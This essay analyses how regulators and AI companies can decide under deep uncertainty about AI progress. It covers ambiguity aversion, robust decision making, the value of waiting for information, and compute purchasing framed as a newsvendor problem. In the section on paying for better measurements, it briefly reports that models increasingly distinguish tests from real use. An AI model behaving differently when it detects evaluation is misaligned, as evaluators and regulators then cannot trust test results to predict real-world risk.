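Higher powers express a stronger aversion. Full preparation wins from the 41st power on, because the choice then depends almost entirely on the higher of each option's two expected costs, which is 30 for full preparation and 32.3 for partial. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that infinite aversion leads to an older model by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, which judges each option by the least favorable of the believable sets of weights. This is milder than Wald's rule, which judges each option by its worst case. The smooth model therefore covers the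 range between expected cost and a form of worst-case reasoning.

An obvious objection is that the model replaces one set of doubtful numbers with more of them. Someone who can't justify a 60% weight on acceleration can hardly justify 95% confidence in an adviser. Data on AI couldn't reveal the curvature of $\varphi$ either, since it describes the regulator's attitude and not the world. Klibanoff and colleagues consider this separation of attitudes from beliefs a strength, because two regulators with the same beliefs can see that they differ only in how much they dislike ambiguity.

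Expected-utility theorists have a deeper objection, that disliking ambiguity is itself a mistake. In decisions with several stages, a person averse to ambiguity may also abandon a plan when new data arrive, even if the plan had allowed for those data. Defenders reply that many thoughtful people stand by their choice of the known urn after hearing the objection. The model can be useful even if this dispute is never settled. In the example, partial preparation ranks first at every power from 1.2 to 40, so the regulator would only have to decide that it is at least slightly averse to ambiguity, not how averse.

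### Robust decision making

All of these rules apply to a fixed list of options. In robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, a US policy research organization, analysts devote much of their effort to improving that list. They propose a policy, test it in many simulated futures, find out where it fails and revise it. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that analyses built on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions when the future is deeply uncertain.

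An early RAND study of climate policy shows how the method works. The researchers began by choosing the options, the measures of success, the uncertain factors and a model to connect them. They compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission technology, both together, and neither. The model simulated how businesses adopt new technology and had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly costs would fall and how much damage climate change would do.

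Next, they generated 1,611 futures that all reproduced the observed history from 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of the century. The three AI curves also match the past data and diverge later, though on a smaller scale. The researchers ran all four policies in each future and calculated the regret in terms of world economic output, without trying to decide which future was most likely.

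Doing nothing and subsidies alone consistently did worse than the tax alone and the combination, so the researchers dropped them. They then looked for the conditions that made each remaining policy fail. The tax alone was best if climate damage was small and new technology spread easily, and the combination was best otherwise. The combination was only slightly worse than the tax under those conditions, but the tax was often much worse in other cases. Finally, the researchers ran a computer search of the inputs they had not yet examined and found no futures that would overturn this result.

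Improving a plan can settle a disagreement that further argument about the weights might not. In the preparation example, partial preparation does badly only if progress accelerates. Suppose the regulator could spend another 3 units on groundwork, such as emergency legal powers and a list of trained reserve staff, and that this reduced the cost of acceleration from 45 to 36. The revised plan would then cost 36, 18 and 11. Its largest regret is 11, compared with 15 for the original plan. Its expected cost is 28.1 for the adviser who gives acceleration 60%, and 21.7 for the one who uses equal weights. These two advisers disagreed before, but the revised plan is now the best option for both. The adviser who gives flattening 80% would still do nothing, and the worst-case rule would still lead to full preparation.

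The method allows different tests of robustness. A common one, which philosophers call robust satisficing, is to look for the policy that does acceptably well in the most futures. The result can depend on what counts as acceptable. If the regulator accepts any cost up to 30, full preparation passes in all three cases, while partial and no preparation each pass in two. If it accepts only costs up to 20, full preparation never passes, and partial preparation is best because it passes in two.

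Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether this norm gets its appeal from hidden probabilities. Counting futures makes sense if they are about equally likely, but the method is meant for situations where nobody can say that. The count also depends on how analysts divide up the possibilities. With a limit of 30, partial preparation passes in two of the three cases. If an analyst split acceleration into ten speeds and partial preparation failed at each, it would pass in only two of twelve cases, although nothing about AI would have changed.

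Mogensen and Thorstad also question why anyone should settle for an acceptable result instead of looking for the best option by some measure that rewards robustness. They use ideas from decision theory and voting theory to motivate the norm of settling and to choose between versions of it, rather than rejecting it.

Some of these objections matter less if robust decision making is a procedure rather than a definition of the right choice. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, raises this question with an example about flood walls, where a preliminary analysis can lead to wall designs that nobody had considered. An institution could use the method to find better options and their weak points, then make its final choice by expected cost or regret. It would still have to defend that choice, but it would be choosing between better plans.

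### Robust decision making for AI

Several authors have proposed a robust approach to AI policy. Sarma and colleagues, also at RAND, separate investments that are worthwhile on any timeline from policies that make sense only on some. In the first group they put technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements assume short timelines, while a wait-and-see approach to the workforce assumes longer ones. This sorting rests on argument and not on simulations. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

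Other proposals take a similar approach. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for putting resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public governance cannot depend on a single forecast of progress through 2030. It recommends gathering information on AI capabilities, applying different controls to different levels of risk, and revising the rules repeatedly. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest to the full method. It explains how simulation models could help find robust AI policies, but its worked examples are only rough sketches of such models.

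No published study seems to have taken real AI policies through the whole cycle of simulation, failure and revision. Such a study could use the AI Futures model and the model by Whitfill and colleagues, which can generate many paths for AI capability, including some in which compute growth slows. It would also need a tested model of how much each path would harm society and how much a given policy would reduce that harm, but that model is missing. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work suggests that even the step from a time horizon to useful output is uncertain.

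Climate researchers are much further along with such rules. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) treats a policy as a schedule of emission cuts and calculates the welfare it would produce under different model structures. It finds the best schedule for each possible state of the world, then tests that schedule in the others. The most robust schedule is the one with the smallest maximum regret across 100 such comparisons. The study also tries minimizing average regret, which gives the same ranking as expected cost with equal weights, because subtracting the lowest cost in each case reduces every option's average by the same amount.

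It may be too early to copy this approach for AI. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, argues that policymakers often can't list the options and outcomes, because the vagueness of the term "AI" leaves the scope of the decision unclear and because AI systems can have effects that nobody considered possible. She writes mainly about governments' own use of AI, and doubts that more time or information will remove this kind of uncertainty. Her argument applies to any decision table whose columns are supposed to cover every possible future. Analysts using robust decision making can add columns as people think of new futures, but they can't test a policy against a future nobody has imagined.

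A rough model could still show which assumptions matter most, including those about costs. In the preparation table, the least certain entry is probably the cost of partial preparation if progress accelerates. Partial preparation remains the best of the three options until that cost exceeds 60 under the regret rule, or 67 with equal weights. Finding out whether the true figure is closer to 45 or to 70 would therefore help the regulator more than a small adjustment to the weights.

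## Acting now or waiting for more data

The regulator could also put off its choice until it knows more. That is worthwhile only if the extra knowledge would improve the choice by more than the delay costs. Economists call the improvement the value of information:

$$\text{VOI} = \min_a \sum_s p_s\,C(a,s) \;-\; \sum_s p_s \min_a C(a,s)$$

The first term is the expected loss from the best action chosen now. The second is the expected loss if the regulator learns which case is true before choosing the best action for it.

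With equal weights on the three cases, the best action now is partial preparation, which costs 22.7 units on average. A regulator that knew the true case would prepare fully if progress were accelerating (a cost of 30), partially if it were growing steadily (15) and not at all if it were flattening (0), for an average cost of 15. Perfect information is therefore worth 7.7 units, the most any forecast could be worth to this regulator. A test that showed only whether progress was accelerating would be worth 5 units, and one that showed only whether it was flattening would be worth 2.7.

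### The cost of delay

Now suppose that late preparation costs $D$ extra units if progress accelerates, because some harm happens before the measures are ready. Waiting to learn the true case then costs $15 + D/3$ on average, which is less than 22.7 only while $D$ is below 23. (The penalty can't exceed 70, because late preparation would then cost more than the 100 units of never preparing.)

The break-even penalty is the value of information divided by the weight on acceleration, so it varies a lot among the three advisers compared earlier.

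| Weights: accelerating / steady / flattening | Best action now | With perfect information | Value of information | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Equal | 22.7 | 15 | 7.7 | 23 |
| 2% / 18% / 80% | 7.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 205 |

Information is worth about the same to the first two advisers, but the first should tolerate only about half as large a penalty for waiting as the second. The third adviser's break-even penalty is above the maximum of 70, so waiting is always the better choice, as expected for an adviser who would do nothing now anyway.

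Imperfect data are worth much less. Suppose the regulator weights the forecasts equally and waits for a test that is right 80% of the time about whether progress is accelerating. It prepares fully after a positive result and partially after a negative one. Its average cost before any penalty is 21.1, a saving of only 1.5 units. A penalty of 4.6 would cancel that saving.

### Lead times

Waiting helps only if the data separate the curves before the regulator has to start work. If a measure must be ready by $T_{\text{need}}$ and takes a lead time $L$ to set up, the condition is

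$$T_{\text{data}} \le T_{\text{need}} - L$$

where $T_{\text{data}}$ is the date by which the data are good enough to change the choice.

Suppose the regulator wants outside testers and a secure government laboratory in place by month 24 of the illustration. Bringing in testers takes three months, so it can leave that decision until month 21. By then, if the choice is between steady growth and acceleration, one measurement with METR's usual error would typically favor the right curve by about 33 to 1, though it would favor the wrong one 9% of the time. As before, real data would do worse. The laboratory takes 18 months, so the regulator must order it by month 6. Waiting until then would do no harm, but a measurement at that point would be hardly better than a coin toss at identifying the right curve.

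The regulator needs the testers before AI systems reach some level of ability, and that date depends on which curve is right. Assuming a fixed deadline therefore understates the risk of waiting to decide. If the level is a time horizon of 1,000 hours, the steady curve reaches it in month 24 and the accelerating curve in month 19. To have the testers ready by month 19, the regulator would have to decide by about month 16, when a typical measurement favors the right curve by only 2 to 1.

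A project with a long lead time may also finish too late to matter, but that risk may be tolerable. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and that there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI comes sooner. The book would then keep 80% of its expected value. On those numbers, a five-year project is a better choice than a quick one if its success would do more than 1.25 times as much good.

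### Option value

The economics of waiting grew out of decisions that nobody can undo. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied the choice between preserving land and developing it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple version with two periods. Someone who develops the land in the first period is stuck with the result. Someone who preserves it can choose again in the second period, after learning how valuable each use has become. If $B_0$ and $B_1$ are the second-period benefits of preserved and developed land, the option value is

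$$E[\max(B_0, B_1)] - \max(E[B_0], E[B_1])$$

The first term is the average benefit if the owner learns the values and then picks the better use. The second is the highest average benefit the owner can get by choosing before learning them. The difference is never negative, because the owner can ignore what they learn.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied the same idea to business investment. Fisher explains their approach with a factory that makes one widget per period forever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the factory costs 900. A widget sells for 100 this year, and from next year the price will be permanently either 150 or 50, with equal odds. At a discount rate of 10%, building now has an expected value of 200 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected value of 341. The firm should wait, even though building now would also make money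 on average.

If the firm waited a year without learning the price, its investment would be worth 182. Delay alone therefore costs 18, learning the price adds 159, and the net gain from waiting is 141. The option values in the two traditions differ in this example, although Fisher argues that they are equivalent. The land formula gives 159, the gain from learning for an owner who has already decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's comparison with building now gives 141. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) had likewise distinguished the option value of the land problem from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

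The net gain from waiting depends on how bad the bad outcome is. If the high price were 170 instead of 150, the gain would still be 141, because the firm would build at the high price whether or not it had waited. If the low price were 30 instead of 50, the gain would rise to 241. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, calls this a "bad-news principle" and traces it to the economist Ben Bernanke.

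Fisher also stresses that postponing a decision has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it afterwards.

### Sunk spending and lasting harm

In environmental policy, both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. A power company that installs pollution filters cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to delay. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere long after emissions fall, so there is also a reason to act early. Pindyck points out that both reasons can apply to the same decision.

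Both hold for the regulator too. If it could recover all the money it turned out not to need, it could prepare fully today and scale back once it knew the true case. Its average cost would be 15, the same as with perfect information, so waiting would gain nothing. If it could recover none of its spending but late preparation worked as well as early preparation, $D$ would be zero and waiting would save the full 7.7 units. Real cases fall between these two. A regulator can reassign staff more easily than it can resell a purpose-built laboratory, and it can repair some harms but not others.

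The theory shows whether each kind of irreversibility favors acting now or waiting, but only estimates of the costs can show which is stronger. Climate economists had far more data than anyone has on AI, and they still disagreed. Pindyck describes a study by Charles Kolstad in which only the sunk cost of equipment mattered. In that study, temperatures rose slowly enough that governments could always cut emissions a little more later, so smaller initial cuts were better. Studies that included a possible catastrophe tended to favor earlier and deeper cuts, but they mostly assumed the catastrophe instead of estimating it from data. Pindyck concluded that research up to 2006 "does not give us the answer".

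A possible catastrophe is a reason to act early only if acting makes it less likely or less harmful. Pindyck cites a model by Harry Clarke and William Reed in which pollution might trigger a disaster that permanently reduces welfare to zero. In their model, society should pollute less now if the yearly risk rises steeply with accumulated pollution, but more now if the risk is the same whatever people do, because it then has less of a future to protect.

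### Starting small

Much of this theory treats the choice as all or nothing, and Hanemann notes that some of its conclusions change when intermediate levels are possible. The regulator could prepare partially at first and do more if progress turns out to be accelerating. For example, the penalty for late preparation might be 30 units for a regulator starting from nothing but 10 for one that already has some staff and legal powers.

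| Plan | Accelerating | Steady | Flattening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial now, no upgrade | 45 | 15 | 8 | 22.7 |
| Wait, then choose | 60 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| Partial now, upgrade if needed | 40 | 15 | 8 | **21** |

Compared with waiting, starting small costs 8 units more if progress flattens but saves 20 if it accelerates.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, finds a similar result for companies adopting AI. Tewari, a venture investor, models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. The firm's gain from AI is its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the available systems. Suppose its skill starts at 1 and a pilot would raise it to 1.2. The systems' quality next year will be 10 or 30, with equal odds, and full deployment costs 12. Without a pilot, the firm deploys only if quality reaches 30, for an expected net gain of 9. With a pilot, the expected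 net gain is 12 before subtracting the pilot's cost. The pilot is therefore worth running if it costs less than 3, ignoring the one-year delay.

Faster expected progress can also be a reason to commit later. If next year's quality were one unit higher in both cases, the value of waiting without a pilot would rise by 0.5, since the firm would deploy half the time, while a system installed today that captured only 30% of later improvements would gain 0.3. A regulator faces a similar problem if it buys testing tools designed for today's models. But Tewari's model leaves out competition, and a firm that waits may lose customers to rivals that deploy sooner.

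Measurements of the AI trend accumulate whatever a regulator does, but many harms come to light only when people use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that learning by use generally favors faster adoption, because regulators discover harms sooner and can react to them. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that society learns about the risks as time passes, and find that adoption should then be gradual. If harm grows in proportion to the productivity gains, faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly.

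In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. Their regulator caps how far a company can scale up an irreversible technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. Keeping the scale small at first preserves the option of stopping later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how much it ignores harm to others. But the regulator still needs its own probability that the technology is dangerous, so the result doesn't remove the disagreement about weights.

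*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing AI development early to study safety with pausing later. An early pause protects more of the development that follows, but a later pause may produce more knowledge, because stronger models can help with the research, and that knowledge has less time to become outdated. In the paper's main scenario, where research is equally productive at any time and its results stay useful, the early pause is best. The later pause is better only if research becomes more productive over time and early results would have become outdated.

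### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face a version of this problem that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage. More than 100 experts helped prepare the report, which does not recommend specific policies.

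The preparation table covers both kinds of mistake, but the regulator has more options than acting early or waiting for conclusive data. It can take reversible steps, and it can act as soon as the evidence changes its probabilities enough that another action has a better expected outcome.

Collecting and reviewing evidence also takes time. The report covers research published before December 2025 and came out in February 2026, a gap of at least two months. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows by about 40% in two months.

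Waiting may also remove the option to act. Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report* quotes a 2025 draft in which experts advising California, drawing on the history of internet governance, warned that the chance to set up effective AI governance "may not remain open indefinitely". A government that waits could learn that it should act only after political support has faded or companies have become too hard to regulate. Acting early has the opposite risk, since companies and officials may adapt to a rule and resist repealing it when the evidence changes.

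### What 2026 settled

Ord thinks the uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is "very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us". He argues that by then governments will have time only for knee-jerk responses, so waiting for certainty amounts to choosing one of the bluntest and least effective options.

Measurements from 2026 largely support his claim about certainty. They ruled out the four-hour ceiling that Ge and colleagues had fitted, and made a doubling time of 207 days look too slow. But they did not rule out a ceiling of a few hundred hours, or show whether the speed-up METR found at Anthropic was a single jump or a continuing increase.

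Evidence can change a decision without settling which case is true. A regulator that began 2026 giving the three cases equal weight should switch from partial to full preparation if it thinks the year's evidence was at least two and a half times as probable under acceleration as under either of the other cases. Someone who trusts METR's conclusions about Anthropic might put the ratio that high. That ratio would be harder to defend from public measurements alone, because the Epoch Capabilities Index showed no comparable speed-up in 2026.

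Ryan Greenblatt's reply to Ord adds another argument for early action. He expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI takes longer, and thinks work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon. If he is right, the table overstates the waste from early preparation, because it counts all 30 units as lost if progress flattens.

### Paying for better measurements

A regulator can also pay for more precise measurements. If the choice is between steady growth and acceleration, halving METR's usual error would cut the chance that a measurement in month 18 points to the wrong curve from about 20% to about 4%. If the measurement is equally reliable when progress is flattening, its value to the regulator with equal weights rises from about 1.5 units to 4.2. Alternatively, the regulator could have the original 80% reliability four months earlier, in month 14, which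 would leave more time for measures with long lead times.

Averaging four measurements would halve the error only if their errors were independent. Repeating the same tests would not remove the errors they share. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A regulator may therefore learn more by paying for different kinds of evidence, such as incident reports and performance on real work, than by paying for more runs of existing benchmarks.

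METR's assessment of Anthropic took only about half a person-year, but it also needed access to unreleased models and private data, which a regulator cannot simply buy. Developers have reasons to keep such information private. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, says that policymakers could help by requiring more transparency and setting up reporting systems that generate evidence. According to Transformer, the California draft recommended outside evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The draft cited the tobacco and energy industries, where companies knew far more than the public about the risks, and argued that outside assessments could have given policymakers the evidence they needed.

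Regulators, data center builders and investors could all use the same measurements, so the total benefit is the sum of what each gains. A buyer that counts only its own gain will spend too little on measurement, which is an argument for public funding or shared costs. Long tasks are also slow to build and check, so a test meant to inform a decision in month 16 has to be under way well before then.

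## Investing in computing capacity

An AI company must order most of its computing capacity a year or more before it knows how much customers will use, so it often can't wait for better measurements. Operations researchers call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

### The newsvendor rule

Suppose a unit of capacity costs $c$, brings in revenue $p$ if customers use it, and is worth nothing if they don't. One more unit is worth ordering as long as $p$, multiplied by the probability that demand will be high enough to use it, is greater than $c$. The best order $Q$ is therefore the one at which

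$$P(D \le Q) = \frac{p-c}{p}$$

where $D$ is demand. If $p$ is $1.5c$, the fraction is one third, so the company should order only up to the 33rd percentile of its demand forecast, well below the median. It will then run short two times out of three. That is the cheaper mistake, because a missing unit loses $0.5c$ in profit while an idle one loses all of $c$.

Suppose demand is one unit today and is equally likely to be 2, 5 or 10 units when the capacity opens. The table gives the average profit in multiples of $c$.

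| Units ordered | $p = 1.5c$ | $p = 2c$ | $p = 4c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| 10 | −1.5 | 1.3 | 12.7 |

In the first column, orders of 2 and 5 give the same average profit, because the three extra units have customers two times in three and on average just earn back their cost. But the smaller order makes a profit of 1 in every case, while the larger one makes 2.5 or loses 2, so even a slightly risk-averse buyer would prefer the smaller. Ordering 5.7 units, the average demand, would be less profitable on average than either. Higher margins justify larger orders, with five units best when $p$ is between $1.5c$ and $3c$ and ten best above $3c$.

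Resale value also justifies a larger order. If the company can recover $s$ from each idle unit, the denominator becomes $p-s$. With $p$ at $1.5c$, recovering half the cost moves the best order from the 33rd percentile to the 50th. But $s$ should be the resale value when the company's own demand is low. A company that has lost customers to a rival may be able to rent its chips to that rival, but if demand is low everywhere, hardly anyone will want them.

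A risk of bankruptcy is a reason to order less. If $p$ is $2c$, a company that orders five units loses $c$ if demand only doubles, and without reserves it could not cover the loss. If it ordered four, it would break even in that case, and its average profit would fall only from $3c$ to $2.7c$. The smaller order is better if bankruptcy would destroy future profits worth more than $c$.

### Amodei's arithmetic

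In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how his company faces this problem. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold each year and was running at about $10 billion a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and the data centers needed by then would have to be built or reserved one to two years ahead. But if he bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

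He had in mind forecasting errors much larger than that 20% shortfall. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the forecast. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would reach $100 billion, a tenth of the forecast. His example is extreme because the compute would cost as much as the forecast revenue, so an order of that size could not make a profit even if the forecast were exactly right.

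Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei used milder numbers, which he called stylized. A company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half to train new models, and earns $150 billion. Revenue is 1.5 times the cost of all the compute, which gives the 33rd percentile, but three times the cost of the half that serves customers, which would give the 67th. The right figure depends on whether each extra dollar of serving capacity needs another dollar of training. Amodei expects the company to use idle chips for research, so they still have some value, though he thinks the returns to extra training diminish.

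He told Patel that Anthropic had bought enough to benefit from strong growth, but that "it won't capture the full 10x a year".

### Demand in 2026

Demand soon exceeded that order. Todd notes that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, which means it tripled in one quarter. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is a pace of $68 billion a year, almost seven times the pace at the start of the year. With tenfold annual growth, revenue would have reached only about four times its starting pace by the middle of that quarter.

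Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that, according to the company's S-1, the prospectus for its November stock market listing, demand has consistently exceeded the compute available. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic filled part of the gap with short-term capacity, which usually costs more per unit. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts that spending at $5.0 billion in one quarter. One supplier was SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the agreement in May, and SpaceX was due to start delivering that same month, presumably because it had built more capacity than it was using.

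The shortage doesn't prove that Amodei should have ordered more. A company that follows the rule will often run short, and the chance to buy late is a reason to order less in advance. If late capacity costs $e$ per unit, a shortage costs only $e-c$ per unit, and the best order is at the percentile $(e-c)/e$. If $e$ is $1.25c$, that is the 20th percentile. But late capacity is available only while someone else has chips to spare, and its price rises when everyone runs short at once. Todd reports that the price of renting compute, which had historically fallen about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months in early 2026.

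Anthropic's growth then slowed. Third-quarter revenue was 47% above the second quarter's, a pace that would multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. A buyer who assumed the first quarter's growth rate would last a year would have ordered 17 times as much computing capacity as one who assumed the third quarter's rate would.

### Current spending and the growth it implies

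Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX*. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year: about $220 billion by Amazon, $195–205 billion by Alphabet, $170 billion by Microsoft and $135–145 billion by Meta. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, and Bank of America's upper estimate, reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), is $1.163 trillion.

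| Plan or estimate | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| The four companies' capital spending, 2026 to 2027, Fitzgerald | 37% |
| The same, with Bank of America's upper estimate | 59% |
| Revenue of Amazon's cloud business in 2027 and 2028, Amazon | over 40% |
| Anthropic's revenue, third-quarter 2026 pace to 2028 forecast | about 75% |

Bank of America may be counting more companies, in which case the second figure is too high. The last row is also uncertain, because Anthropic's forecast of $190–200 billion for 2028 comes from press reports on a leaked draft of its prospectus, as described in Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026).

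Every row shows less than twofold yearly growth, the slowest rate in the newsvendor example. This does not show that these companies expect a slowdown, because a company that orders for the 33rd percentile of its forecast will seem more pessimistic than it is, and suppliers limit what anyone can spend. Microsoft, for example, cut its 2026 figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Amodei estimated in February that the industry's yearly additions of compute were growing threefold. The spending estimates for 2027 imply only 1.7- to 2-fold growth in those additions, given that a dollar has bought about 25% more computation each year.

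Long-term commitments are larger than a year's spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations, some of which run past 2031 (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026). Anthropic's commitments came to $900.9 billion in its November 10 filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Earlier reports gave lower totals. Reuters took its figure of $518 billion from a confidential draft, and MarketWatch reached $807 billion by combining contracts with different terms (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026).

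Anthropic does not need tenfold growth to meet its existing commitments. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. At $1.50 of revenue per dollar of compute, it would need $106 billion of revenue, 56% above the third-quarter pace. From then until the end of 2030, it owes about $117 billion a year, which would require 2.6 times that pace. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion when it listed. Together, these sums would pay for more than two years of its commitments if it had no revenue and no other costs. Its position is much safer than the one in Amodei's example, at least until it signs more contracts. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* reports, citing two unnamed people, that the company plans to double its computing power next year from more than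 3.5 gigawatts.

### Contracts that move the risk

A lease mainly changes who pays for construction. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares Anthropic's spending on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with its signed leases that had not yet begun. Other companies own the leased assets and can borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay. Anthropic still bears the risk of low demand, because it can't end leases such as those for $161.2 billion of chips from Broadcom. If Anthropic defaulted, the owners and their lenders would bear the loss.

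Other contracts shift some of the risk. Tom's Hardware's list shows that Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even if it doesn't use the capacity, while Nscale, a smaller cloud company, can bill only for what it delivers. Either side can leave the SpaceX agreements, now worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. This protects Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX has the most reason to leave when compute is scarce and prices are high. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the SpaceX capacity could end before its long-term replacements arrive.

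A supplier that allows cancellation needs other customers for the returned chips. It can spread the risk if demand shifts from one AI company to another, but not if demand flattens across the industry.

Companies can also order in stages, putting up buildings first and buying chips later. About 35% of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to data centers, which last seven to 40 years, and 65% went to servers and networking, which generally last six. Suppose costs divide the same way in the newsvendor example, revenue is 1.5 times cost, and the company can order chips after it learns demand. It should build data centers for five units. Its average profit rises from 1 to 1.65, and if demand only doubles, it loses 0.05 instead of 2. The gain is smaller in practice because chips also have long lead times, and Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

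Suppliers sometimes finance their customers. In April, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and may invest up to $20 billion more, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of shares when Anthropic listed. This money helps the customer survive a bad year, but a supplier could lose its sales and its investment at the same time.

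Anthropic's customers carry little of the risk so far. Most of its revenue depends on usage, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The company now offers discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years. In June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue for services it had not yet delivered, around 1% of what it has since committed to spend.

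### Capability and revenue

Even someone who knew the future time horizon exactly could not calculate how much capacity to order. Amodei told Patel that he was fairly confident about the technology but much less sure when revenue would follow. He thought AI might match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one or two years, but trillions in revenue could take another year or two, or conceivably five. According to the Observer article, whose writer works with large businesses, many of these businesses still use AI for basic tasks that older models could already do.

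A company can also lose market share while its models improve. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, although METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in earlier years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period of poor quality relative to rivals. METR's data also included unreleased models, which bring in no customer revenue until they are on sale.

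Industry revenue can appear to accelerate even when no company's growth speeds up. Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized eightfold in early 2026. Over most of that time, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 4 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their total goes from 5 to 24 to 149. The total's annual growth rises from 4.8-fold to 6.2-fold, although each company's growth rate is constant. An investor who fitted an accelerating curve to the total would overestimate future revenue, because the total can never grow more than tenfold a year.

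Demand for AI services also differs from demand for chips. Meta expects its Muse model to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If customers used ten times as much AI and each task needed a tenth of the computation, a company would need no additional capacity. Cheaper AI also attracts more use, so forecasters have to estimate both the efficiency gain and the additional use it causes.

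### Competition

Under the newsvendor rule, a missed sale costs only the profit on that sale. In a competitive market, a customer who can't get service may go to a rival and stay there. If each unit of unmet demand also loses future profit worth $c$, the best order in the 1.5-times example rises from the 33rd percentile to the 60th. The larger order may be right for each company, but a customer who switches companies is not lost to the industry. If every company builds extra capacity to keep customers from leaving, some of it will probably stand idle.

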